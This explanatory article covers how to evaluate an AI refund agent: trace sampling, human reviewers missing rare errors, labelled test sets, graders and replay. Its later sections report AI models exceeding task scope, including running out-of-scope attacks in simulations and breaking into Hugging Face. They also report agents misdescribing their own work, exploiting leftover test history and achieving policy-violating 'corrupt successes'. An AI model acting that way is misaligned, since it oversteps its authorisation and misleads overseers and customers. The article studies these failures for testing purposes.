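Suppose the shop tries to avoid this by reading all 47 escalations and a random tenth of the other 953 cases. On average, those 95 cases contain 1.2 missed escalations. If the team pools everything it has read, it counts 28 requests that the agent escalated correctly and about one that it missed. It then concludes that the agent catches about 96% of the requests that need a human, when the agent actually catches 70%.

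The team can correct the estimate by weighting each group properly. It read only a tenth of the cases that the agent settled alone, so each miss found there counts as about ten. That gives an estimate of 12 misses and 28 correct escalations, or 70%. This method is right on average but very noisy. In more than a quarter of such checks, the 95 traces would contain no misses, and the team would estimate that the agent catches everything.

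### Why people miss rare errors

The reader may overlook some of the missed escalations she comes across, although we have assumed so far that she recognises them all. In psychologists' experiments on visual search, people look for a target among other items, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, and tend to miss it more often when targets are rare. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues brought this low-prevalence effect to wide attention. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which the share of targets people missed was four times as large when targets appeared in 1% of bags as when they appeared in 50%.

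The effect has replicated well. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, and separated how well people can tell targets from other items and how much evidence they want before reporting a target. Rarity had no reliable effect on how well people could tell targets apart, but it made them demand much more evidence, with an average shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that journals favoured striking results, so the true average could be lower. The effect was also stronger when people were told after every answer whether they were right. People who read traces seldom get such feedback, so they may be less affected than people in many of the experiments.

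Even experts miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's routine breast screening. They spread the cases over nine months so that cancer stayed rare, at about 1% of what the 14 radiologists saw. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed in routine screening.

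The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways too, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. The researchers doubt that the readers tried harder in the laboratory, because in the clinic the readers believed the scans came from real patients.

This research may not apply to agents, since none of it studied them and a trace is text, which a reader can search and check against a policy. But the new version misses escalations in 1.2% of requests, which makes them about as rare as the cancers in the clinic. If the shop's reader also overlooked 30% of the missed escalations in the traces she read, her chance of finding none in 50 traces would rise from 55% to 66%, and she would need to read about 350 traces instead of 250 to be 95% sure of finding at least one.

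A more recent explanation is that people's minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for rare or common targets and attributed most of the misses to this. If the same is true of people reading traces, they would miss less in short sessions than in a long day of reading.

### Ways to read better

People who favour reading can reply that these weaknesses come from careless reading, and that a team can organise the reading better. One simple fix is a checklist on which the reader records, for every trace, whether the claim exceeded $200, whether the customer had claimed before, whether the agent looked that up, and whether any tool returned an error. This directs her attention to things that aren't in the text. Another is for her to decide whether to escalate, from the request and the policy alone,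 before she sees what the agent did. That should make her less likely to accept the agent's reasoning just because it sounds good.

Research on visual search suggests that looking more carefully may not be enough. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that did not reduce the effect: showing people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at, making them wait before answering, filming them, and splitting each display into two halves. Having two people search gave mixed results.

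The effect disappeared when researchers asked people which item looked most like a target, instead of whether a target was present. But people then pick an item every time, even when there is no target. The effect came back when another team also asked whether the chosen item really was a target. A team reviewing traces could still have its readers pick the most doubtful decision in every batch of 20 and ask a colleague to check it against the policy, which would mean 50 checks per 1,000 requests. Whether this works on traces is an open question.

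There is better evidence for seeding errors, where the team hides cases with known errors among the real ones and tells the reader afterwards whether she caught them. Airports similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to find a letter T among L-shapes, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback to every 250 real ones, the students found more of the real targets, and false alarms stayed below about 2%.

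In a second experiment, the students looked for two letters, T and O, and improved mainly on the one that appeared more often in the seeded displays. For the shop, this would mean that seeding $600 claims helps readers notice large claims but does little for repeated small ones.

Other results are less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of seven earlier attempts to reduce the effect succeeded. That attempt used a burst of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* concludes that inserting known cases does not improve detection more than having two people screen.

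Seeded errors can also measure how much a reader misses, and Evans and colleagues suggest using them to audit radiologists. If the shop hides ten missed escalations among the traces and the reader catches seven, she catches roughly 70% of them. If she also finds seven real ones, the true number is probably closer to ten. Wu applies the same principle to automated checks by breaking something to see whether the check fails. One such trial exposed 67 checks that had passed for months because they ran no code.

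Comparing the two versions directly would perhaps save the reader the most work. If the shop runs both on the same 1,000 requests, without paying any real refunds, she needs to look only at the requests on which they disagree. In the shop's example, there would be between 8 and 54 of these, including every new missed escalation. At least one in six would be a new miss, compared with about one in 83 among all the requests, so she would no longer be looking for something rare. She should not know which version made which decision, in case she expects the new one to be better.

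This comparison can't reveal an error that both versions make, and some of the disagreements will be due to chance. Someone also has to say which of the two decisions was right. Once the reader has recorded her answers for 54 requests, the shop has 54 labels it can reuse to test the next version.

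## The case for labelled test sets, and how their cases are chosen

People who favour labelled sets would keep those 54 answers and check every later version of the refund agent against them. Once someone has recorded the right answer for each case, software can count the errors, compare two versions on the same cases and repeat the comparison after every change. Labels also stay the same until somebody edits them, whereas a reader has to judge each trace afresh and her standards may drift over the months.

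Anthropic argues for tests by describing a team that has none. The team waits for complaints, reproduces the fault by hand, fixes it and hopes nothing else got worse. When a stronger model comes out, the team needs weeks to try it, while a competitor with tests can upgrade in days. Anthropic sells such models and so gains from quick upgrades, but the claim is plausible because a few hundred cases can run overnight. The same runs record how long each task takes and what it costs.

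A labelled test set takes work up front, and the benefit comes later. Anthropic reports that the team behind Bolt, an agent that builds apps, spent three months building a testing system when Bolt already had many users. A test set can also give false confidence if its cases don't resemble real use, so much of the effort should go into choosing them.

### Naming the decision

The shop needs a question with two possible answers, asked at a definite moment: given the customer's request and everything in the shop's systems, should a human take over before the agent pays or refuses the refund? Whether the agent handles refunds well is too broad a question to have a label.

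The phrase "everything in the shop's systems" makes the agent responsible for facts it could have looked up, including those in a claim history it never opened. The word "before" means that paying the refund and then telling the support team is the wrong decision.

The agent makes other decisions in the same conversation, such as whether the customer is owed a refund. One test case can have a label for each decision, but the shop should count each decision's errors separately, because a new version of the agent can get better at one and worse at another.

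### Writing the rule

The shop's policy tells the agent to escalate large, repeated or suspicious claims. Two members of the support team could easily disagree about whether a customer's third claim since spring counts as "repeated". Anthropic's standard for a good test case is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and this policy doesn't meet it. The shop therefore rewrites the policy, so that the agent must escalate if any of these is true:

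- The customer claims more than $200, whatever the agent offers to pay.
- It is at least the customer's third claim in three months.
- The customer's account contradicts the order record.

In all other cases the agent settles the claim alone. Some labels will remain open to dispute, which a later section takes up.

The agent's prompt needs the same rule as the labels. If the prompt still uses the word "repeated" but the labels are based on "third claim in three months", the test measures whether the agent can guess what the shop meant. Work on a labelled set therefore often begins with correcting the prompt.

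Ordinary code could check the first two conditions. A real shop would probably do better to let code decide those cases and leave the agent only the third, which requires comparing a customer's story with the records. In this example, the agent applies all three.

### Collecting the cases

Anthropic suggests starting with whatever developers already check by hand before a release, then going through the bug tracker and the support queue. The shop would add the missed escalations that its reader found, and some of the claims that the support team complained were sent to it for no reason.

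Past failures alone make a poor regression test. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, so a set made up only of the old version's mistakes can't reveal any, and the new version can't score worse than the old one on it.

The support queue has the opposite bias. The team judges about 36 escalations a day to be necessary, so in three days the shop could collect 100 cases that need a human. But the old version escalated all of them, so it would score perfectly on them, and an equally good new version would probably score lower.

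A random sample of ordinary traffic avoids both problems, but it takes a lot of labelling. Only 4% of the shop's requests need a human, so someone would have to label about 2,500 requests to find 100 that do. Code can speed this up by applying the first two conditions, so that people only have to judge whether what the customer says contradicts the order record.

The shop should also write cases at the boundary of the rule, such as claims for $199, $200 and $201, or a third claim that comes 89 or 95 days after the first. These check whether the agent applies the rule exactly, and ordinary traffic may contain very few of them.

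A set needs plenty of easy cases too. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) asked five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 to classify online comments and discussions as toxic or non-toxic, and treated each pair of models as a possible upgrade. They ran the models 20 times on the same text to see how much their answers varied. In 63.8% of the regressions, the answers didn't vary at all. An upgrade can evidently break decisions that a model makes the same way every time, and a set of only borderline cases might miss this.

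Some cases have to come from imagination. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) lists six kinds of risk, including misuse and instability after an update, and gives each its own tests. The shop might write a case in which a customer asks for a $300 refund and falsely says a manager has already approved it. Husain's objection that people imagine the wrong errors applies here to some extent. But if the shop waits for a real customer to try this, it pays the first false claim and possibly many more before anyone notices.

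The shop should record where each case came from, because a score on boundary cases, unlike one on ordinary traffic, gives little evidence of how often errors affect real customers.

### Pairs that differ in one fact

A useful way to write cases is in pairs that are identical except for the fact that decides the label:

| What both cases share | Agent should settle alone | Agent should escalate |
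|---|---|---|
| $180 coffee machine, delivered nine days ago | Customer's first claim | Customer's fourth claim this month |
| Damaged lamp, customer accepts $190 | She claimed $195 | She claimed $240 |
| Customer says the parcel never arrived | Courier has no record of delivery | Courier has her signature |

An agent that never looks up the claim history has the same information in both coffee-machine cases, so it will usually make the same decision in both and get one of them right. It then scores 50% if the shop counts individual cases, but zero if the shop passes a pair only when both decisions are right. An agent that escalates everything also fails every pair, and one that decides by tossing a coin passes a quarter of them.

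The shop can also write pairs in which an irrelevant fact changes and the decision should stay the same. In one case the customer is polite, and in the other she is furious and threatens to write a bad review. If the agent escalates only the second, it is responding to her tone.

When an agent fails a pair, the developers know which fact it mishandled, so the fault is much easier to fix. Because the shop invented the pairs, they can't show how common the fault is in live traffic.

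### Keeping some cases hidden

A developer who can see a failing case may make it pass without fixing the behaviour it tests. For example, if the agent fails the coffee-machine pair, the developer might add a line to the prompt about repeated claims for kitchen appliances. The agent would then pass the pair but still give a refund to a customer making her fourth claim for shoes.

The usual remedy is to hide some of the cases, perhaps a quarter, from the developers. If the score on the visible cases rises from 84% to 95% and the score on the hidden ones barely changes, the developers have mostly fitted the prompt to the visible examples. The two cases in a pair should be either both visible or both hidden, since anyone who has seen one can easily guess the other.

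Companies that train models face the same problem, because a model trained on cases that resemble the test may pass without learning the general behaviour. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, therefore discusses how the tests relate to the model's training and what the results imply about generalisation.

Hidden cases also become less useful with reuse, because each time the shop uses them to choose between two prompts, it fits its choice a little more closely to those cases. It can replace them with new failures from live traffic. Anthropic advises giving a test suite a clear owner and letting the people closest to users, such as product managers and support staff, write many of the cases.

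### Why both answers must appear

Anthropic warns that "one-sided evals create one-sided optimization." If the shop tested only claims that need a human, an agent that escalated everything would score 100%, and developers trying to raise the score would push the agent to escalate more.

When Anthropic added web search to its Claude.ai chat product, the model had to search for things like the weather, but not for answers it already knew, such as who founded Apple. The team wrote test cases of both kinds, and still needed many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests to find a good balance between searching too much and too little.

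A test set that matches the proportions of live traffic includes cases with each answer, but overall accuracy on it can still mislead, as it does for the shop. In one of the datasets that Ma and colleagues used, 41 of 1,000 comments are toxic, so calling every comment non-toxic would score 95.9%. The best of their 20 combinations of model and prompt scored 93.8%.

The shop therefore collects 100 ordinary requests that need a human and 100 that don't. An agent that always escalates scores 50% on this set, and so does one that never escalates. If the two versions from the running example behave as they do in live traffic, they score:

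| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated, of 100 that need a human | 90 | 70 |
| Settled alone, of 100 that don't | 98 | 98 |
| Accuracy on the balanced set | 94% | 84% |
| Accuracy in live traffic | 97.7% | 96.9% |

The agents behave identically in the last two rows. Requests that need a human make up half of the balanced set, so the drop that barely affects live accuracy lowers the score on that set by 10 points.

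Even on a balanced set, overall accuracy can stay the same when the agent's decisions change. For example, a new version might catch 20 more difficult cases but needlessly escalate 20 more easy ones. The shop should look at the two error rates separately and treat overall accuracy as a summary.

### From test results to live counts and costs

An accuracy of 84% on the balanced set doesn't mean that the agent gets 16% of live requests wrong. To estimate what customers will experience, the shop multiplies each error rate by the number of live requests it applies to:

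missed escalations per day = 40 × miss rate

needless escalations per day = 960 × needless escalation rate

The new version misses 30% of the cases that need a human, or 12 a day, and needlessly escalates 2% of the others, or about 19 a day. These counts match the running example. The calculation works only if the test cases are about as hard as live requests of the same kind. If the shop included its boundary cases and past failures in the calculation, the error rates would probably be too high.

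The shop also needs a random sample to estimate that about 40 requests a day need a human. If 20 of 500 sampled requests do, the true number could plausibly be from 26 to 61 a day, and the new version would miss between 8 and 18 of them. The comparison between versions is much more certain than the daily total, because the new version misses three times as many as the old one whatever the true number is.

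In the running example, a needless escalation wastes $5 of staff time. A missed escalation loses $100 but saves the $5 that escalating would have cost, so its net cost is $95, as much as 19 needless escalations.

It would be natural to apply these weights directly to the errors on the balanced set, but this gives the wrong answer. Consider a third version of the agent that is very cautious:

| | Old version | New version | Cautious version |
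|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, of 100 that need a human | 10 | 30 | 2 |
| Needless, of 100 that don't | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Cost of the errors on the test set | $960 | $2,860 | $250 |
| Missed per day | 4 | 12 | 0.8 |
| Needless per day | 19 | 19 | 115 |
| Cost of the errors per day, to the nearest $5 | $475 | $1,235 | $650 |

On the test set, the cautious version's errors cost about a quarter as much as the old version's. In live traffic they cost over a third more, because the shop gets 24 easy requests for every difficult one. A miss costs the shop $95 and a needless escalation costs $5, but a percentage point on the miss rate adds only 0.4 misses a day ($38), while a point on the needless escalation rate adds 9.6 escalations a day ($48).

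These weights are averages, so if a few fraudulent claims for thousands of dollars account for most of the losses, the shop should weight those cases separately.

### Slices

The shop now knows that the new version misses more cases, but it doesn't know which ones. A slice is a group of similar test cases that the team tracks separately. Here the obvious slices are the three reasons to escalate:

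| Slice | Cases | Old version escalates | New version escalates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim above $200 | 40 | 37 | 38 |
| Third or later claim in three months | 35 | 31 | 12 |
| Account contradicts the order record | 25 | 22 | 20 |
| All cases that need a human | 100 | 90 | 70 |

Nearly the whole drop is in repeated claims. A developer would probably look first at whether the new version still opens the claim history.

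Ma and colleagues proposed slices as the unit for regression tests of language models, with a test failing when the score on a slice changes by more than a chosen threshold. They found single cases too unstable. An upgrade turned 10.9% of the models' answers from right to wrong on average, so a test that flagged every such case would almost always fail. They found overall accuracy too coarse. It fell in 58.8% of their comparisons across upgrades, prompts and datasets, but even when it rose, the upgrade broke at least one previously correct answer 87.9% of the time.

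Their results also suggest that regressions cluster. Toxic discussions made up 42.5% of a dataset from GitHub but accounted for 90% of the regressions. Most regressions were therefore cases where an upgraded model missed toxicity it had caught before, much as the shop's new version became worse at noticing claims that need a human. The study covers one task, 174 GitHub discussions and models that are long out of date, so its percentages may not be typical of today's agents.

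The GitHub discussions came with descriptions, such as whether the toxicity was political, which made slicing easy. Many test sets have nothing like this. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, describe a way to find slices automatically and to guess which of them a change has damaged without rerunning every case. They tried it on a coding agent with 500 real software issues. The method goes like this:

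1. Run the old version on every case and keep the logs.
2. Reduce each log to ten numbers that describe how the agent worked, such as the share of its turns it spent on testing.
3. Divide the cases into slices of roughly 5 to 19. Cases in a slice should have similar numbers, and the old version should have solved nearly all of them or nearly none. The software starts with random divisions, then combines and alters the better ones over thousands of rounds.
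4. Run the new version on one to four cases from each slice.
5. Predict from these runs which slices got worse, using a classifier trained on other changes, and list those slices first.

To check the predictions, the researchers also had full results for both versions in four changes:

| Change | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
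| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for the agent's commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

In the first row, the agent solved more issues overall but did worse on a quarter of the slices. This shows what an average can hide, but the count of regressed slices is probably too high. Muse and colleagues call a slice regressed if it has even one more failure than before. They also built the slices so that the old version had mostly succeeded or mostly failed on each one. A slice on which it solved everything can only stay the same or get worse, so ordinary variation between runs would make some slices look regressed even if the agent hadn't changed. Running the old version twice would show how many slices look regressed from this variation alone.

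CASPER's ranking beat a random order by between 7.7% and 49.5%, measured by the share of damaged slices a developer would find by working down the list, averaged over every point at which she might stop. It usually did better when it ran more cases from each slice, and the smallest gain came when it ran only one case per slice after the switch from Devstral to Kimi. The study covers only coding, and another kind of agent would need its own ten numbers. A team with 200 short conversations would find it simpler to run them all. CASPER makes more sense where each run takes an hour or costs several dollars.

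### Regression suites and capability suites

Anthropic distinguishes regression suites from capability suites. A regression suite checks whether the agent can still do what it used to do, and its pass rate should be nearly 100%. A capability suite measures what the agent can't yet do reliably, so it should start with a low pass rate.

The distinction between regression and capability suites affects how a team interprets a drop in the score. If a regression suite of 150 cases has passed in full for months, four failures after a prompt edit are a good reason to investigate, but four more failures on a capability suite where the agent passes about 30% of cases may well be chance.

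The old version of the refund agent fails 12 of the shop's 200 cases, so the full set isn't a regression suite in this sense. The shop could move the cases that the agent passes consistently into a regression suite and put the rest in a capability suite, along with harder problems such as the customer who splits a $600 claim into four. As the agent improves, the shop can move cases from the capability suite to the regression suite. The shop should also keep the full set of 200, because a suite of only cases the agent passes can't be used to estimate live error rates.

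Descript, whose agent edits videos, runs separate suites for these two purposes. OpenAI also uses regression tests to check whether jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) from earlier rounds of testing work on GPT-6 Astra.

### Starting with 20 to 50 cases

Anthropic calls 20 to 50 simple cases from real failures "a great start" for a test set, because changes early in development tend to have large effects, which small samples can show. It says that teams often put off testing because they think they need hundreds of cases, and that the delay makes the work harder because they then have to reconstruct their definition of success from a live system.

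For the shop, 20 cases that need a human would be enough to detect a severe regression. If the number escalated fell from 18 to 6, the drop would be too large to attribute to chance. A fall from 18 to 14, the same drop from 90% to 70% as in the running example, could easily be chance. Anthropic accepts that mature agents need larger and harder sets, and a later section covers how large they should be.

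To catch regressions, a team should also add some cases that the agent already gets right, because the cases it fails can't be used to detect regressions until it passes them.

### Keeping to scope in frontier models

The most advanced models now face a similar binary decision about whether to stay within a task's limits or exceed them to finish it. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, published an evaluation of this on 28 September 2026. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on systems outside its task's scope in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

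In these tests, a newer and more capable model was therefore over four times as likely to make the wrong decision. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such behaviour. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have noticed it was in a simulation and acted differently.

OpenAI reports almost the opposite result from its own test, which it built from what it learned when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The test gave the models difficult or impossible tasks. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its permitted targets in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. A team that had seen only this test would have concluded that the upgrade solved the problem.

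Both results could be correct, since the two tests put the models in different situations. Perhaps OpenAI had largely fixed the kind of failure it already knew about, and AISI's simulations prompted another kind. AISI says that past incidents are valuable for testing new models, but that finding failures no earlier model has shown is still an unsolved problem. Results from a labelled set can be precise for the situations it contains but badly wrong for others.

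The day after AISI's evaluation appeared, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release Astra's successor in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that in internal tests the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". It also described what it had done less accurately than its predecessor did.

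Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* says that the model was, however, less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. A test that measured only whether the model finished its work would have counted the new version as an improvement. Jain said it remains hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. Anthropic had the same difficulty with web search, where the stakes were much lower.

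OpenAI has not published the error rates behind its decision, so outsiders can't judge how large the regression was. Still, the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra identified a specific fault, whereas testers of the April 2025 GPT-4o update could say only that something felt off. OpenAI held GPT-6.1 Astra back and said it would look for the cause. AISI has since tested a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but the test described in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* measured its skill at hacking, which is little evidence of whether it stays within its limits.

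## How the agent is run and its decision graded

An automated test gives the agent a labelled case, lets it act on a copy of the shop's systems, and checks what it did there. For example, the case of the customer making her fourth claim this month, for a $180 coffee machine, is labelled "escalate".

### One refund case from start to finish

The test begins by restoring a clean environment, which is a fresh copy of a small database. It contains the customer, her order and her three earlier claims, but no refund for the coffee machine and no ticket for the support team. The test also fixes the date, because in four months her earlier claims would be too old to count and the label would be wrong.

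Every run needs its own copy of the test environment, because anything a previous run leaves behind can change the result. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the edit history from earlier runs.

A copy that leaves out irrelevant data can also make the agent look better than it is. Barton's *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* describes tests of an agent that investigates software failures at Datadog, a monitoring company. The team's early test environments held only the data related to each failure, and the agent did better in them than in real investigations. When the team added unrelated services and background errors, the pass rate fell by roughly 11%. For the shop, a realistic copy would include the customer's other orders and some irrelevant notes on her account.

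The customer then sends her first message. The agent may ask for her order number, so the test needs a simulated customer who can reply. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer and an airline, uses a language model to play the customer. The model receives instructions, hidden from the agent, about who she is and what she wants. These must be specific enough that the policy allows only one outcome.

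Simulated customers make mistakes too. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, reports that the simulated customer had an error rate of 40% in the retail tasks and a critical error rate of 12%. In the new telecoms tasks, where the customer can do only what a simulated phone allows, the rates were 16% and 6%. If one message can hold everything the agent needs, a fixed message is probably safer than a simulated customer.

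The agent acts until it finishes or reaches a limit on the number of steps. The grader, which here is ordinary code, reads the decision from the database and compares it with the label:

```
function run_case(case, agent):
    shop = restore(case.database, case.date)
    customer = start_customer(case.instructions)
    trace = agent.run(customer, shop.tools, max_steps = 30)

    ticket  = shop.has_ticket_for_human(case.order)
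    settled = shop.has_refund_or_refusal(case.order)

    if settled:        decision = "do not escalate"
    else if ticket:    decision = "escalate"
    else:              decision = "none"

    save(case.id, agent.version, decision, case.label, trace)
    return decision == case.label
```

The code checks for a refund or refusal before it checks for a ticket, so an agent that issues a refund and then opens a ticket for the support team fails. The result is "none" if the agent did none of these things, for example because it ran out of steps. This counts as a failure, but the shop should track it separately because the cause may be a broken tool rather than a bad decision.

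The test stores the whole trace along with the decision. When a case that used to pass starts to fail, a developer can compare the two traces to see where the new version acted differently.

### Reading the outcome and not the closing message

The agent might end the conversation by saying that a colleague will be in touch, without having opened a ticket. A grader that read only this message would record a correct escalation, even though the support team would never hear of the claim. The database is also easier to grade, because the grader only has to check whether a ticket exists, while the agent could word its message in many ways.

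τ-bench grades mainly by comparing databases. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but will settle for whichever option saves her more money. The correct result is a database in which the agent has returned the bottle and changed nothing else. The agent's messages must also contain two figures that she asked for, 54.04 and 41.64. The score is the product of the two checks, each worth 0 or 1, so the agent has to pass both.

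Barres and colleagues added checks on specific facts. A telecoms task might begin with the phone in airplane mode, and the agent passes if the phone has a working connection at the end. They also confirmed that the check fails before anyone applies the correct solution and passes afterwards. The shop can test its own grader the same way by opening a ticket by hand.

For a binary decision, checking specific facts is usually better than comparing whole databases, because a full comparison would fail an agent that escalated correctly but also left a harmless note on the customer's account.

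An agent can also pass a database comparison by accident. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, describe a τ-bench task in which a customer asks to cancel or change a ticket, but the airline's rules allow neither. The agent passes if the database is unchanged. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused both requests but offered her a new booking, which the rules permit. It passed only because the simulated customer ended the conversation in the same message that accepted the offer, before the agent could book. The booking would have changed the database, so the agent would have failed.

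### Replaying a recorded incident

After an agent makes a mistake in production, a team can use Chawla and Koul's tool, Chronicle, to build a test from the trace. Developers mark each point at which the agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. Chronicle saves the input and output each time a run passes one of these points, and can later return the saved output without running the step again.

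In a full replay, every marked step returns its saved output. In a cut-point replay, the developer chooses some steps to run live with new code, and the rest return their saved outputs.

In one of Chronicle's recorded failures, the model took the refund amount from the order number. Suppose a developer then caps the amount the refund tool can pay. The cut-point replay takes the model's first step from the record, so the tool receives the same wrong amount. The tool runs live, and the test passes if it refuses to pay. Rerunning the whole agent would be a weaker test, because the model might choose the right amount this time and the test would pass even without the cap.

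The benchmark contains six failures:

| Incident | What went wrong | Fix under test |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | Amount taken from the order number | Cap on refunds |
| Invoice | Money sent in the wrong currency | Currency check |
| Trade | Dollar amount read as a number of shares | Cap on the trade's value |
| Email | Message sent to too many people | List of allowed recipients |
| Payout | Another account substituted for the right one | Account check |
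| Deletion | Production file removed | Block on the deletion |

In all six cases, the cut-point test failed the faulty code and passed both the fixed code and a harmless edit. A baseline that returned the recorded output for every step failed all three versions because it never ran the new tool code.

Chawla and Koul also made 192 small deliberate changes to the fixed tools, such as turning "greater than" into "greater than or equal to". The tests flagged 51. Another 110 made no difference on the recorded input, and the remaining 31 altered details that the tests are designed to ignore. None of the unflagged changes let the recorded mistake through again. But a recording tests only one input, so replaying a $600 refund can't detect a change in the limit from $200 to $250.

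In this small demonstration, each agent has only three steps, a fixed script stands in for the model, and the researchers wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together. They acknowledge that the results show that the mechanism works but don't measure how many faults it would find elsewhere. The approach is appealing in practice because all six tests run in about four milliseconds without calling a model.

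Chronicle stops with an error if the new code reaches a recorded step more or fewer times than the old code did. It doesn't detect a change in the order of the steps if the new code reaches each one the same number of times.

Replay is much less useful for testing a new model. In the coffee-machine case, the old agent never opened the claim history, so if a new model does, the record contains no response to return. *The Replay Gap* (Gonuguntla, 2026) measured how soon new runs depart from the record. The study took recorded runs of a coding agent, rebuilt the state of the computer partway through, and let a different model continue live. When the switch came 30% of the way into the run, 74–77% of the new runs departed from the record at the next action, compared with 6–35% when the same model continued. After an early switch, only 3–8% of the remaining recorded steps matched the live run.

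The study used two small models that solved at most 3% of their tasks, so it gives little evidence of how often the final result changes. Its suggested remedy is to restore the database to its state at the chosen moment and run everything after that live.

The three methods therefore detect different faults:

| Method | What runs again | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full re-execution | Model, tools and surrounding software, on a restored database | A decision changed by a new model, prompt or tool | A past failure that depended on a model output the new run doesn't repeat |
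| Full replay | Only the code between the recorded steps | A software fault, such as misreading a refund call | Any change in the model, prompt or tools, because their outputs come from the record |
| Cut-point replay | The chosen steps and the code between them | A safeguard that no longer stops the recorded mistake | Changes to the steps that come from the record, and failures on other inputs |

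To find out whether a new model escalates less often, the shop has to run its 200 cases in full. Replay is more useful for checking that a software fault the shop has already fixed stays fixed.

### The dispute over grading the path

Anthropic advises teams to grade what the agent produced, not the steps it took. It found that tests requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid sequences that the test's author didn't expect. For example, two versions of the refund agent may check the claim history and the order record in different sequences. Both can reach the right decision, but a test that required one sequence would fail the version that used the other.

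Grading only the outcome can miss a bad procedure. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can pass τ-bench even if it processes a return without the customer confirmation that the policy requires. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that τ-bench can also check individual actions, but that in most tasks these checks don't count toward the main score.

Cao and colleagues call such a result a corrupt success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* points out that a result can't be both a corrupt success and a false success, because a corrupt success passes the outcome check and a false success fails it.

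To count corrupt successes, Cao and colleagues ran three models four times on each τ-bench task and had GPT-5 grade the traces. A run kept its pass only if the agent also followed the policy, described the policy correctly, reported data accurately, did what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered her questions. Success rates fell considerably:

| Model | Retail, outcome only | Retail, procedure too | Airline, outcome only | Airline, procedure too |
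|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the original successes contained a violation, depending on the model and the type of task. In retail, Mistral beat Kimi on outcomes alone but did worse when the procedure was graded too, so a team choosing between them by outcome could have picked the model that breaks more rules.

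Some of the violations are serious. In one run, a passenger falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up her record, which listed her as a regular member, but still described her as Gold when it passed the case to a human. The database was correct, but that person could easily have given her compensation she wasn't owed. In another run, the agent told a passenger that his flight left at 5 p.m. when it left at 11 p.m.

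A single violation of any kind was enough to disqualify a run, even an incomplete description of a rule about changing tickets, so the range of 27–78% is not the share of successes in which the agent took a forbidden action. The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed about 95% of them. By their count, 50 of the 131 involved a breach of policy in what the agent did or decided. The others involved errors such as misstated rules, invented details and promised actions that never happened. Many of these errors matter to customers, but they aren't wrong decisions about whether to pay. The models date from 2025, so current ones may have quite different rates.

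The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic objects to requiring a fixed sequence of steps, but its own example of a refund test requires the agent to call a tool that verifies the customer's identity. Cao and colleagues object only when the agent breaks a rule, even if it takes unusual steps.

A sensible middle course is to require a step only if skipping it is itself a wrong decision, such as checking a customer's identity or getting her confirmation before processing a return. If the agent pays someone without checking who she is, and she turns out to be the real customer, the database looks right, but the agent would have paid an impostor too.

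The test probably shouldn't require the agent to open the claim history, because that would mostly penalize agents that learned about the customer's earlier claims from another tool. An agent that ignores those claims already fails the shop's paired cases.

The shop should also write each requirement loosely, so that the identity check must come before the refund but doesn't have to be, say, the third step. Code can verify this from the trace. It is harder for code to tell whether the customer really confirmed the return, so that check may need a person or a model judge. The shop should record violations of these requirements separately from the decision, so that a version that escalates correctly but has stopped checking identities isn't mistaken for one that has stopped escalating.

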